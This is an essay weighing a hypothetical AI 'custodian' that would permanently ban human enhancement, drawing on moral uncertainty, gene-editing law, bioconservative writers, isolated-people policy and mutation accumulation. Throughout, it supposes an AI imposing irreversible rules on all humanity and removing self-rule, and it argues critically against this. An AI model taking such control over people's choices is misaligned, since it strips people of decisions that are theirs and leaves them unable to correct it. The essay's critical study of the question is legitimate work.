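Suppose that people would certainly enhance themselves without a custodian, which is the assumption most favourable to custody. Custody is worth 60 on both scales. If the bioconservative's credence in her own scale is c, enhancement is worth 40c + 1,000(1 − c). Choosing custody gains her 20 if her scale is right and loses her 940 if it is wrong, so she should choose it only if c is greater than 940/960, or about 98%. If she is 95% sure of her scale, enhancement is worth 88 and she should still reject custody.

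This calculation assumes that a point on one scale is worth the same as a point on the other. William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend the rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), but only for cases where the moral views are comparable in this way. It's hard to say what would make them comparable. Suppose we multiply every number on the bioconservative scale by 50. She still ranks the four futures in the same order and still prefers custody only when p is above two thirds, so her view hasn't changed. But she now stands to gain 1,000 from custody if she is right, so custody wins whenever her credence is above about 48%.

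The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several attempts to solve this problem. One looks for common ground between the rival views and uses it to set the exchange rate. The table does this, because both scales put custody 60 above extinction. That seems fair if both people value ordinary human life in the same way. But a bioconservative might say that an unmodified life has a dignity that transhumanists fail to appreciate, and then the two would also disagree about the gap between custody and extinction.

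Ted Lockhart proposed treating moral views equally by assuming that the difference between the best and worst available options is the same size on every view's scale. If custody and enhancement are the only options, custody ranks higher whenever the bioconservative's credence in her own view is above 50%. If free restraint and extinction are also available, her gain from custody is 20 out of a range of 100, while the transhumanist's loss is 940 out of 1,000, so her credence has to be above about 82%. It is odd that adding two options she doesn't choose should affect her ranking of the other two so much.

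She could avoid comparing scales by acting on whichever view she thinks most likely. If she were 51% sure of bioconservatism, she would choose custody and ignore a 49% chance that enhancement would have been enormously better. This seems reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same criticism with the example of someone who has 49% credence that certain animals matter morally and harms them massively for a tiny human benefit.

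Comparing scales has the opposite danger, that a view with very large numbers can decide the outcome even if it is unlikely to be true. If the transhumanist gave enhancement a value of a million, a credence of about one in 50,000 in his view would be enough to rule out custody. A bioconservative could respond by giving it minus a million. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this problem "swamping" and traces it to the way the rule assigns values. He suggests asking how much we would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. Both numbers would then at least measure the same person's desires, though she might find it hard to say how much she would want a posthuman future if transhumanism were true.

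Van de Poel, in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, rejects the rule for decisions about acceptable risk, because moral theories are hard to compare and because he thinks its results are not justifiable. His worry is especially serious for an AI custodian, whose builder would be risking everyone else's future on her own confidence in a moral view.

We therefore shouldn't rely much on the 98% figure. But custody scores only 20 higher than enhancement on the bioconservative's own scale, a modest gain for something she could never reverse if she were wrong.

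### Keeping options open

Unlike people in custody, people who freely decline enhancement can later choose it. If we again take the table at face value, then for a bioconservative who is 90% sure of her own view and has to choose between custody and enhancement, custody is worth 60 and enhancement 136. If she could first find out which scale was right, she would choose custody in one case and enhancement in the other, and her prospects would be worth 154. That is 18 more than enhancement, so she should be willing to give up as much as 18 to wait and find out.

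The figure of 18 depends on the disputed exchange rate, but waiting has some value whatever the rate if she might learn something that would change her decision. However, people who would have taken the ageing drug will die while she waits.

Enhancement could be hard to reverse too, since people whose values it had changed might approve of it however it turned out. Blackford wants the small steps he recommends to include "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations". People who grew up in custody might likewise come to approve of the ban, and their approval would be equally weak evidence that it was right. Blackford adds that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem good to us, such as the loss of many sexual taboos. A custodian could prevent such changes permanently.

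Open options are only valuable if people use them well. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, calls option value "neither clearly positive, nor big" when discussing whether to reduce the risk of extinction. A bioconservative who thinks people will eventually be tempted into enhancement, and won't be able to go back, may similarly see the option to enhance as a standing danger. But she could be wrong that people would choose badly, and custody would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

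### How custody compares with extinction

If the alternative to custody were an AI that killed everyone, almost all people would prefer custody, but for different reasons. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of what people go through in dying out. Jan Narveson, for example, saw nothing bad in humanity coming to an end if everyone freely decided not to have children. On this view, custody is better than extinction because it spares more than eight billion people an early death and the despair of knowing they are the last.

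This is a very strong reason to prefer custody, but it concerns only the people alive at the time. On the same view, once they had lived out their lives, there would be nothing wrong if later generations in custody freely chose to have no children.

Others think that extinction would also be bad because of what would be missing afterwards. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity survived for another ten million years with a steady population.

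Custody would avoid more or less of this loss depending on what people value about the future. If they value the 500 trillion lives, custody could preserve nearly all of them. It could also preserve singing, friendship and jokes, which are among Samuel Scheffler's examples of what would vanish with humanity. If they value people's ability to act on moral reasons, custody would leave that ability intact in private life but take away the largest decisions. If they mainly value the bliss and intelligence of posthumans, custody would lose these as completely as extinction would.

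In the table, custody is 60% of the way from extinction to the best future for the bioconservative, but only 6% for the transhumanist. For the transhumanist, custody is therefore nearly as great a loss as extinction, even though everyone survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* likewise treats a stable global totalitarian regime that humanity never escapes as an existential catastrophe. But it also argues against dividing futures into those close to the best and those nearly worthless, and a bioconservative who values custody at 60 would place it far from both.

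Including extinction in the earlier calculation makes custody look better. If people are as likely as not to enhance themselves, the free future is worth 70 to the bioconservative as long as humanity survives. If the chance of extinction without a custodian is more than one in seven, the free future is worth less than 60, and she should prefer custody. But this is a reason to favour the ban itself only if enhancement would cause the extinction.

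A value of 60 also does not mean that custody is good. The bioconservative's scale sets extinction at zero only for convenience. If we subtract 80 from every number on it, free restraint is worth 20, custody −20, enhancement −40 and extinction −80. She would still prefer custody whenever p was above two thirds. She could think life in custody was bad and accept it only because she expected something worse otherwise, as a prisoner might accept a life sentence to avoid execution.

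## Restraint that people choose and restraint imposed on them

Many bioconservatives want the law to stop people by force, so they can't object to a custodian merely because it would do the same. Ronald Bailey reports in The New Atlantis that when someone asked Fukuyama whether a government has the right to tell its citizens that they have to die, he answered "Absolutely". Bailey also quotes Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, who thought individual choice was the "worst possible way" to settle the question of life extension. Annas and colleagues wanted a treaty with no opt-outs. If police may stop someone from buying a drug that slows ageing, it isn't obvious why an AI may not.

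Suppose three men never drink. Tom gave up alcohol through willpower. Dick lives in a dry county, where he and most of his neighbours voted to ban its sale. Harry is in prison. All three have healthy livers, so if only health matters, it makes no difference why they are sober. If self-control matters, only Tom has clearly shown any. Dick is a harder case because he may never feel tempted when he can't buy alcohol locally, but he helped to decide what sort of county he lives in and can vote to change it.

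A legal ban on enhancement puts people in Dick's position. It could prevent an enhanced ruling class about as well as a custodian would, as long as people obeyed it. But it also takes away each person's chance to show humility by declining. A mother who would never have edited her child's genes can't decline if nobody is allowed to offer. A bioconservative who wants individuals to be humble should be wary of all bans and rely on persuasion. One who supports bans but rejects custody has to find value in a people deciding for itself, even though some of its members are outvoted.

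### How far people have held back

Governments already forbid some enhancement, mostly as a side effect of broader bans. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. It therefore rules out gene therapy to make a healthy man stronger, but also repairing the gene for a fatal illness in an embryo that will become a child. It doesn't cover ordinary drugs such as growth hormone.

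By 2023 the convention bound 30 countries. *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Schennach, 2023), a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, cites a survey of 96 countries with relevant policies. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. In July 2026 Japan's parliament made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Japanese scientists may still do basic research on disease, but they have to submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days.

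The United States has no such crime in federal law. Instead, Congress stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos by attaching a short rider to a yearly spending bill. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the 2027 bill, which passed the House in June, includes the rider again.

Scientists and firms have also asked for restraint. In May 2025 three gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, which makes changes that pass to descendants. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies that wanted to make such editing normal. Smith and Hunt (2026) defend the moratorium in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, arguing that there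 is little medical need for editing, that nobody has proved it safe, and that serious ethical and governance questions remain.

Most of this is caution rather than bioconservatism, since better science could remove the worry about safety and a moratorium expires. Schennach's committee, made up of politicians from across Europe, went further and took a bioconservative position. In a draft recommendation that it adopted unanimously in 2023, it wanted to keep the ban "even if and when the technology is considered safe and effective enough".

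A few companies are pushing the other way. In 2025 three startups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were considering editing embryos for pregnancies, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have since closed because of money and internal conflict, according to a news story carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. But Manhattan's co-founder, Cathy Tie, has started another company, Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, September 2026). The New York Times reported in June 2026 that another firm, Nucleus Genomics, would support the next stage of Dieter Egli's research at Columbia University on base editing, a method that rewrites DNA without fully breaking it.

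These companies mostly talk about disease, but few patients need the editing they hope to sell. Couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disorder can usually screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 such disorders, which estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, stated the commercial implication on a slide at a 2025 conference: "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement."

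Parents may not have to wait for gene editing to choose their children's traits. According to AllSides, some startups say they can already help parents pick embryos that will have higher IQs or a preferred height. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, says such selection is "not for the few, but for everyone". Bans on editing don't stop embryo selection, because it alters nobody's genes, but Sandel's worry about parents who design their children fully applies to it.

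This record gives bioconservatives only modest encouragement. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who produced the first gene-edited children, spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, according to Scientific American. But editing can leave an embryo with a mixture of altered and unaltered cells, and doctors can't check every cell without destroying the embryo. It is easy to give up something that might injure your child, and nobody has yet had to refuse a version of embryo editing that works. The record is therefore limited evidence of how likely people are to abandon restraint, which the earlier ranking of futures depended on.

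### What people say they would choose

In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to "treat a serious disease or condition" that a baby would have at birth, Undark reports. Yet majorities in 16 of those countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Perhaps people want the cure but dislike the research behind it, or perhaps they had different things in mind when answering the two questions. According to Pew's own report, approval was much lower for enhancement. In the median country, only 14% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, though in India 64% did.

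In a later survey, in November 2021, Pew asked 10,260 American adults about widespread gene editing to greatly reduce babies' risk of serious disease. Thirty per cent thought this would be a good idea for society, 30% thought it a bad idea, and 39% weren't sure. For their own baby, 48% would want it and 49% would not. Only 20% would want a computer chip in their brain to help them process information faster and more accurately.

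In a survey published in *Science* in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked roughly 6,800 Americans to imagine safe, free ways of slightly raising a child's chance of getting into a top-100 college. About 68% said they would probably use a test-preparation course, compared with 38% for screening embryos and 28% for editing an embryo's genes.

These answers are a rough guide at best. All three surveys predate the embryo-editing startups, and Sam Riedijk, a Dutch medical psychologist, told Undark that the framing of a question can sway the response. Opinion can also change quickly once a technology works. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that in vitro fertilization (IVF) was against God's will. In August 1978, a month after the first IVF birth, Gallup found that most Americans were in favour of it.

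Most people seem to distinguish curing a baby from improving one, but a large minority of Americans would do both, more than 70 million adults if the 28% in Meyer's survey is about right. An AI custodian could claim that its ban on enhancement carried out what most people in most countries wanted. But a uniform ban overrides everyone who would have chosen enhancement, and it does little for those who would have declined anyway, unless other people's choices would hurt them.

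Legislatures can write laws that accommodate divided opinion on germline editing. *The future of embryo engineering and fertility research in interdisciplinary collaboration* describes a 2019 Japanese survey in which about half the respondents accepted germline editing for research on disease, while one in four strongly opposed editing research whatever its purpose. Japan passed a law seven years later that allows basic research but forbids pregnancies from edited embryos, though India could decide differently.

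Bailey thinks that even an elected majority should leave the choice to individuals. Following Rawls, he argues that people who reasonably disagree about ultimate questions shouldn't use political power to impose their answers. He offers the Amish as a model, since they decline much of modern technology, live among people who don't, and can leave. Roache and Clarke also mention the Amish, but as an example of the isolated minority that bioconservatives may become.

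Restraint that people choose can evidently last for generations if a community supports it, which is encouraging for bioconservatives. The Amish have grown from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today, and most people who grow up Amish choose as young adults to join the church.

Chosen restraint may be harder to sustain against enhancement. An Amish farmer can still plough with horses when his neighbours use tractors, but parents who refuse enhancement might see other people's cleverer children take all the university places. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University told Undark that he expects many parents would use editing reluctantly. A parent who had suffered racial discrimination might abhor altering a child's skin colour and still feel that a responsible parent had to do it. This pressure is a good reason for a common rule, but it doesn't settle who should make the rule.

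### A democratic ban and a custodian's ban

The legislators who passed these bans were not thinking about AI, so any comparison with an AI custodian is an inference. Both houses of Japan's elected parliament voted for its ban, but the American rider is about 100 words in a bill that also funds agriculture. Few voters can have heard of it, and no future child voted for either law. Still, a member of Japan's parliament who votes to ban embryo editing gives up the option for her own children too. An AI custodian might well have better judgement than a legislature, but it has no children or genes, so it would not be subject to the restriction it imposed.

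Democracies also have to give reasons that people can answer. Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention obliges governments to see that the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine are publicly discussed. Committees re-examined Article 13 between 2020 and 2022 and, according to the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022), decided that the conditions for changing it were not met. They also clarified what counts as preventing or treating a disease. Objections put to the committees could have led to a different rule. A custodian might explain itself better than any committee and reply patiently to every objection, but a woman who raised one it could not answer would still not get her drug.

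The biggest difference between today's bans and custody is that people can repeal the bans. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee had to vote to put the embryo rider back into a spending bill, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reported. The rider would lapse if Congress stopped renewing it. Treaties are more durable, but countries can amend the Oviedo Convention, or withdraw from it at a few months' notice. The possibility of repeal is a weakness for a bioconservative who mainly wants humanity to stay unmodified, but a strength for one who values the decision to hold back, because people make that decision again with each renewal.

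People can also leave a country whose laws they dislike. Undark reports that a co-founder of Bootstrap Bio talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras, and that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates. Bioconservatives see this as a loophole, and they have a point, since a ban that people can avoid by going abroad won't keep humanity unmodified. But nobody could have escaped the treaty that Annas and colleagues wanted if every country had joined it, so the chance to leave separates custody from existing laws but hardly from the law that some bioconservatives hoped for. People could still campaign to change a worldwide treaty, though.

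### Leaving isolated peoples alone

In Brazil, a far stronger society tries to protect isolated peoples by keeping its distance from them. Some small groups in the Amazon still live without regular contact with outsiders. For much of the twentieth century, government expeditions left out metal tools to draw such groups in, and disease usually followed. An expedition reached the Panará in 1973, and within about two years influenza and other infections had helped reduce them from several hundred people to 79. In 1987 the government's Indigenous agency, FUNAI, adopted a policy of not seeking contact. It tries to keep loggers and miners off the land where isolated groups live, and steps in only if a group is in serious danger.

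Defenders of this policy argue that contact can kill and is irreversible, and that these groups show by their behaviour that they want to be left alone. In 2005, a man who was the last survivor of his people wounded a member of a FUNAI team with an arrow. The agency protected his patch of forest from the surrounding ranches, and he died there in 2022 without ever accepting contact.

The case against the policy is that it lets people die of treatable illnesses. A child with pneumonia may need a cheap antibiotic that her parents have never heard of and so cannot have refused. In 2015 the American anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* that isolated groups were unlikely to survive in the long run, and that carefully planned contact, with doctors at hand, would be more humane. Hill had interviewed people who had come out of isolation, and he reported that they had stayed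 hidden out of fear rather than a wish to be alone. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, called the proposal dangerous.

Which side is right may depend on the group and on how good the doctors are. But even at its most protective, the policy restrains outsiders, not the people it protects. In June 2014 several members of an isolated group approached a village in the Brazilian state of Acre and caught influenza. A government medical team treated them and did not withhold medicine to preserve their way of life.

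A closer parallel to custody would be an agency that sent doctors into the forest but caught any girl who set out for the town school and brought her home, because it prized people who couldn't read. Most defenders of the no-contact policy would surely be appalled. The custodian provides better medicine than FUNAI, since it treats every disease, but gives people much less choice. Isolated parents don't know that antibiotics exist, whereas the woman of fifty knows which drug she wants. Contact is irreversible, as enhancement might be, but FUNAI lets the people who would have to live with the result decide whether to make it.

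### Restraint over machines

People could also try to keep the decision about enhancement for themselves by never building an AI that could take it from them. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity should decide, through its governments, not to build AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence that matches or exceeds the best humans. He would have governments track and cap the computing power used for AI, both by law and through security features in the chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. Companies could still build what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which lacks that combination of properties. He expects it to transform medicine while people stay in control.

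Aguirre lists human bioengineering among the things people have already chosen to limit, so he sees his proposal as a similar restraint. But a ban on enhancement restricts what people may do to themselves and their children, while his limits restrict what they may build. The woman of fifty could still have her drug if researchers developed it with narrower tools.

A bioconservative who fears custody therefore has good reason to support Aguirre, although his plan would do nothing to keep people unmodified. Some people want enhancement because of AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering, told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". He hopes a more intelligent next generation could help prevent this. Those children would need about twenty years to grow up, so his hope seems to depend on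 something like Aguirre's limits.

Restraint is also much harder with AI than it has been with embryo editing. Repairing embryos would help a small number of couples, whereas companies that automate human labour hope to capture a large part of the world's yearly output, which Aguirre puts at $100 trillion. He says what is missing is political and social will, and companies have kept building more capable systems since he wrote.

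Aguirre allows that people may eventually choose to build something like a custodian, in the form of systems "more like wise and powerful benefactors", provided that humanity as a whole makes the decision deliberately. If everyone alive voted for such a benefactor and asked it to bar enhancement, the restraint would be their own, like that of a gambler who asks casinos to turn him away. Missouri has let gamblers do this since 1996. The ban was originally for life, but since 2012 people have been able to apply to come off the list after five years. The comparison does not extend to later generations, because a gambler cannot put his grandchildren on the list.

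## Where the arguments stop: disease, inherited change and permanence

An AI custodian that barred enhancement would first have to decide what counts as enhancement, and the best-known bioconservatives offer little help with that. They are clearer about medicine. Sandel says that healing honours nature, and Kass describes medicine that restores a patient's natural wholeness as a "servant and aid to nature's own powers of self-healing". Neither gives the custodian any reason to withhold a cure, for example from a child with leukaemia, to keep humanity natural.

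### Why Kass distrusts the line between therapy and enhancement

Kass nevertheless calls this distinction "inadequate to the moral analysis". "Enhancement" might mean more of something or something better, and he asks whether a drug that improves memory and a drug that erases selected memories could both qualify. Health is also hard to define, especially in psychiatry, where he thinks diagnoses are notoriously vague. The average for a trait like height can move. If doctors use growth hormone to bring short people up to the average, people who used to be average become short and can ask for it too.

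Sandel reports that the 2003 American approval of growth hormone covered healthy children whose projected adult height was in the lowest 1%. A custodian that followed this rule would never finish treating people, because there is always a lowest 1%. It could use a fixed height instead, say 160 centimetres, but it would have no biological reason to choose 160 over 165.

Kass also suspects that some treatments are dubious even though they restore something natural, such as helping women bear children after menopause or men of sixty keep playing professional ice hockey. His deepest reason for distrusting the line between therapy and enhancement is that a healthy body is itself finite and frail, so a patient restored to health will still grow old. He would rather ask which uses of biotechnology are good and which are bad.

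An essayist can reasonably ask which uses of biotechnology are good or bad, because readers who disagree can ignore him. Kass said he was only trying "to open the questions". An AI custodian that acted on its own judgement of good and bad uses would settle the matter for everybody.

### An edit against HIV and a drug against ageing

Some people are born resistant to most strains of HIV because they have two copies of a gene variant that leaves their white blood cells without working CCR5, a protein those strains need to enter the cells. He Jiankui was trying to reproduce this resistance when he edited embryos. If a safe injection could give adults the same resistance, it would, like a vaccine, be hard to class as either therapy or enhancement.

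The arguments are easier to apply than the labels. Sandel approves of preventing illness as well as curing it. The things Kass wants to protect include natural procreation, the human life cycle and erotic longing, but not susceptibility to infection. Even the treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted would allow the injection, since it doesn't change anyone's descendants, but it would forbid the same edit in an embryo. Sandel might worry that parents who choose the embryo edit want to "master the mystery of birth", though parents who hope to protect their daughter from HIV aren't choosing what sort of person she will be. A custodian with an equally good pill could refuse the edit without letting anyone fall ill, but if it had no such pill, refusing would amount to withholding medicine.

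The ageing drug that the woman of fifty wants is a harder case. Sandel thinks a drug that reversed age-related memory loss would "straddle the line", because it would cure no disease but would restore abilities a person once had. He also says everyone would welcome a gene therapy that reversed the muscle loss of old age. Kass admits that it is hard at first to see any objection to such a therapy, but he argues that even preserving youthful vigour without lengthening life could make death harder to accept. The two men agree about curing disease but apparently disagree about using medicine to keep old people strong.

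Saying that ageing isn't a disease doesn't settle the woman's case. The custodian treats heart disease, cancer, dementia and kidney failure, all of which become much more common with age. If she gets them one after another from the age of seventy, the custodian will cure each in turn. The drug might prevent all four by slowing the process behind them. It would be odd to allow the four cures and forbid the drug, unless the purpose was to limit how long she lives. Only the argument that a good life needs a built-in limit supports that purpose, and that argument would also count against the cures if they kept her alive long enough.

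### Small improvements

A total ban would also forbid many things that most bioconservative arguments do not oppose. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* distinguishes enhancement within the normal human range, such as taking the wakefulness drug modafinil to think more clearly, from enhancement beyond it. It concludes that partiality for humanity may raise doubts only about the second kind. Agar makes a similar distinction. Even Kass does not consider it cheating for a concert pianist to take a drug that stops her palms from sweating, and this use seems unlikely to lead to a master race.

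Sandel's objection also applies to small enhancements. A father who wants five centimetres of extra height for a healthy son may show the drive to mastery as plainly as one who wants fifty. But Sandel doesn't propose to outlaw tutoring, even though a father who hires a team of tutors may show that drive just as plainly.

The best reason to forbid small improvements is that they add up. If a pill raised everyone with an IQ below 130 to exactly 130, nobody would leave the human range, yet the least intelligent person alive would have a score that only about 2% of people reach now. Kass makes a similar point about longevity. He finds it hard to object to one person choosing three extra healthy decades, but thinks the social consequences could cancel the benefit if everyone did the same. He also expects people to choose the same fashionable improvements, which might raise "the floor" of human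 possibility but greatly lower its ceiling.

These are reasons to limit how far an enhancement goes or how many people use it. Human lawmakers might still prefer a total ban, because they can't inspect every clinic and may expect any exception to widen. Neither reason would apply to an AI powerful enough to enforce a total ban worldwide. It could let the pianist take her pill and watch for the effects that worry Kass.

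### How an unmodified population changes

Even a perfectly enforced ban would not keep humanity genetically the same. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, sequenced the genomes of a family of 28 and estimated that 98 to 206 new mutations arise each time parents pass on their DNA. About 75 of these change a single letter of DNA. Most new mutations come from the father, and older fathers pass on more. Noyes, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates*, counted fewer kinds of mutation and found an average of 95 per child among 73 children.

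Most of these changes do no harm. Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, put the number of harmful ones at between two and ten per person. The lower figure comes from a short calculation. A person has about 6 billion letters of DNA, and roughly 55% of them lie outside the stretches that consist mainly of inactive "jumping genes". This 55% evolves 5.7% more slowly than the rest, which suggests that natural selection removes about 5.7% of the mutations there. The chance that any given letter changes is about 1.1 in 100 million per generation. So the expected number is:

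0.55 × 6,000,000,000 × 0.057 × 0.000000011 ≈ 2.1

Harmful mutations tend to disappear because people who carry them die younger or have fewer children. Suppose each mutation reduces a carrier's expected number of children by 1%. A mutation then lasts about 100 generations on average, and if two new ones arise per person in each generation, a typical person carries about 200. If medicine shrinks the disadvantage to 0.1%, a mutation lasts about 1,000 generations, and the number per person climbs slowly towards 2,000. It would be 214 after eight generations, or about two centuries, and would take roughly 700 generations, nearly 20,000 years, to reach the halfway point of 1,100.

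Geneticists disagree about what this would do to people's health. Lynch warned in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016) that medicine was weakening natural selection, and estimated that people's underlying physical and mental performance would fall by about 1% per generation in populations with good medical care. Arslan, Willführ and colleagues called for data on such questions in *Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation are best studied empirically* (2018).

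Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) estimated how much accumulating mutations reduce fitness in mice, in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*. They bred 55 lines by mating brothers with sisters for 21 generations, choosing the parents at random so that natural selection had little effect. They also froze embryos near the start, thawed them years later and raised their descendants alongside the other mice. Litters in the mutation-accumulating lines were 3.6% smaller than those descended from the frozen embryos, a loss of about 0.2% per generation. The result was also consistent with no loss, or with one about three times as large.

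After adjusting for the higher human mutation rate, Chebib and colleagues estimate a loss of 0.38% per generation, or about 3% in 200 years. They think the true figure is probably much lower, partly because inbreeding exposes harmful mutations that an ordinary second copy of the gene would mask, and partly because natural selection still acts on people. They see no cause for concern in the foreseeable future. But custody has no end date, and if people did lose a constant 0.38% per generation, the loss would reach about a third after 3,000 years.

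A loss of this kind can stay hidden. A child with type 1 diabetes would die without insulin, but with it she can grow up and have children. If more people inherit a tendency to the disease, more will need insulin, but they may live good lives as long as the supply lasts. Chebib and colleagues note that the loss would appear if conditions worsened and natural selection returned. Under custody, this could make people steadily more dependent on their ruler. After 20,000 years they might be unable to survive without its medicine, so they could hardly leave even if it let them.

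In simulations by Matheson and colleagues, rare helpful mutations made up for the many slightly harmful ones. A population with a 10% higher mutation rate adapted faster, raising its fitness by a tenth in 127 generations instead of 151. This is some evidence against the fear that older fathers will ruin the species. It is weaker evidence about custody, because the simulations changed the mutation rate but left natural selection at full strength. Helpful mutations spread only because their carriers have more children, so a custodian that evened out people's chances of having children could slow that spread too.

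### Accepting drift or managing births

Bostrom considered slow genetic change in 2002 and set it aside. His example was a fear that people with high intellectual achievements were having fewer children, though he noted that IQ scores had risen dramatically. He also thought evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue moot, and he had just mentioned that parents would soon be able to choose their children's genes. A permanent bar on enhancement would rule that out. He placed this kind of decline in a class of disasters he called crunches, and wrote that people would have to look more closely at crunches if technological progress slowed substantially.

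The custodian could let people change. Someone who shares Cohen's attachment to existing things might accept this, since gradual change need not break humanity's shared history. But our species is only about 300,000 years old, and after a million years of custody our descendants might differ from us considerably. That outcome would satisfy Sandel and Habermas, because nobody would have designed those descendants, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted to preserve present human nature.

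To prevent this, the custodian would have to control reproduction. In 1950 the geneticist Hermann Muller argued that deliberate control over who had children was the only alternative to an eventual return of natural selection. Matheson and colleagues point to the "dark legacy" of earlier attempts to sort people by how many harmful mutations they carried. The custodian could repair embryos instead of choosing parents. About 130 million babies are born each year with roughly 100 mutations each, so the custodian would have to review some 13 billion changes a year. It might correct only those that cause serious disease, which would count as therapy, but the rest of the genome would keep drifting.

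The AI could also use frozen embryos, as Chebib and colleagues did with their mice. If it froze a few million in its first year and had women carry them every few thousand years, it could keep humanity close to its original genetic state indefinitely. The children would be genetically unmodified, but they would not be the biological children of the people who raised them. Sandel objects to parents who try to master the mystery of birth, and the AI would have mastered it more completely than those parents could.

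### Caution has to end somewhere

Some bioconservative arguments are warnings about ignorance. Kass agrees with environmentalists who tell us to "go slowly" with nature, and thinks we should apply their advice to ourselves. Evolution has made the human body and mind complex and delicately balanced, so an ill-considered improvement could easily do damage. This is a good reason to wait, but it weakens as people learn more. If 10,000 volunteers had taken the ageing drug for eighty years without ill effects, anyone who still opposed it would need a different argument. Under a permanent ban there would be no volunteers, so people would not learn the drug's effects, and the custodian could keep citing that ignorance as a reason for the ban.

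Kass is also concerned that we don't know which goals are good, and drug trials couldn't resolve this. But the people who built a custodian wouldn't know either. In discussing how parents raise children, Kass says that the variety of human cultures should make us "modest about the superior wisdom of our own way". Anyone fixing a rule for the next million years, or about 37,000 generations, has even more reason to be modest.

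Arguments that don't rest on ignorance could last longer. Habermas's claim that a designed daughter can never design her designer would be as true in a million years as it is now, but it applies only to designed children. The bias Cohen defends would protect whatever existed at the time, including people who had gradually become very different from us. Fukuyama's fear for equal rights depends on how people would treat one another, which could change in a century. The claim that a life needs a built-in limit comes closest to supporting a ban lasting millions of years, but only a ban on greatly lengthening life.

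It would also have to be certain enough to impose on people who could never reconsider it. Kass worries that decisions about biotechnology will shape the world for people who "inherit, not choose" the result. Everyone born under a permanent bar would also inherit it without choosing it.

### Losses that the arguments can't excuse

An AI custodian might defend everything it took from people as necessary to keep them human. Bioconservative arguments could justify taking, at most, what was needed to prevent the enhancements they oppose.

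Stopping people from enhancing themselves doesn't require ending astronomy or most of biology. Some research on disease could also lead to enhancement, but a custodian able to police every use of a discovery doesn't need to prevent the discovery. If it closed the laboratories anyway, it couldn't cite Kass in support, because he hopes biomedical science will keep producing cures for his grandchildren.

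The arguments don't justify ending self-rule either. Kass includes the activities of "leaders and followers" among the human activities worth defending, and he lists drugs that make unruly people docile among the misuses of biotechnology. Sandel argues that eugenics is unacceptable even without coercion, but he doesn't say that the coercion was harmless. His case against designing children gives no reason why people under a custodian shouldn't elect whoever runs their courts and schools.

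People would also have to keep arguing about right and wrong. Kass and Sandel both wrote because they thought people had not yet found the words for their unease about enhancement. If an AI custodian banned people from looking for those words, after a few generations even those who agreed with the bar on enhancement would no longer know any of the reasons for it.
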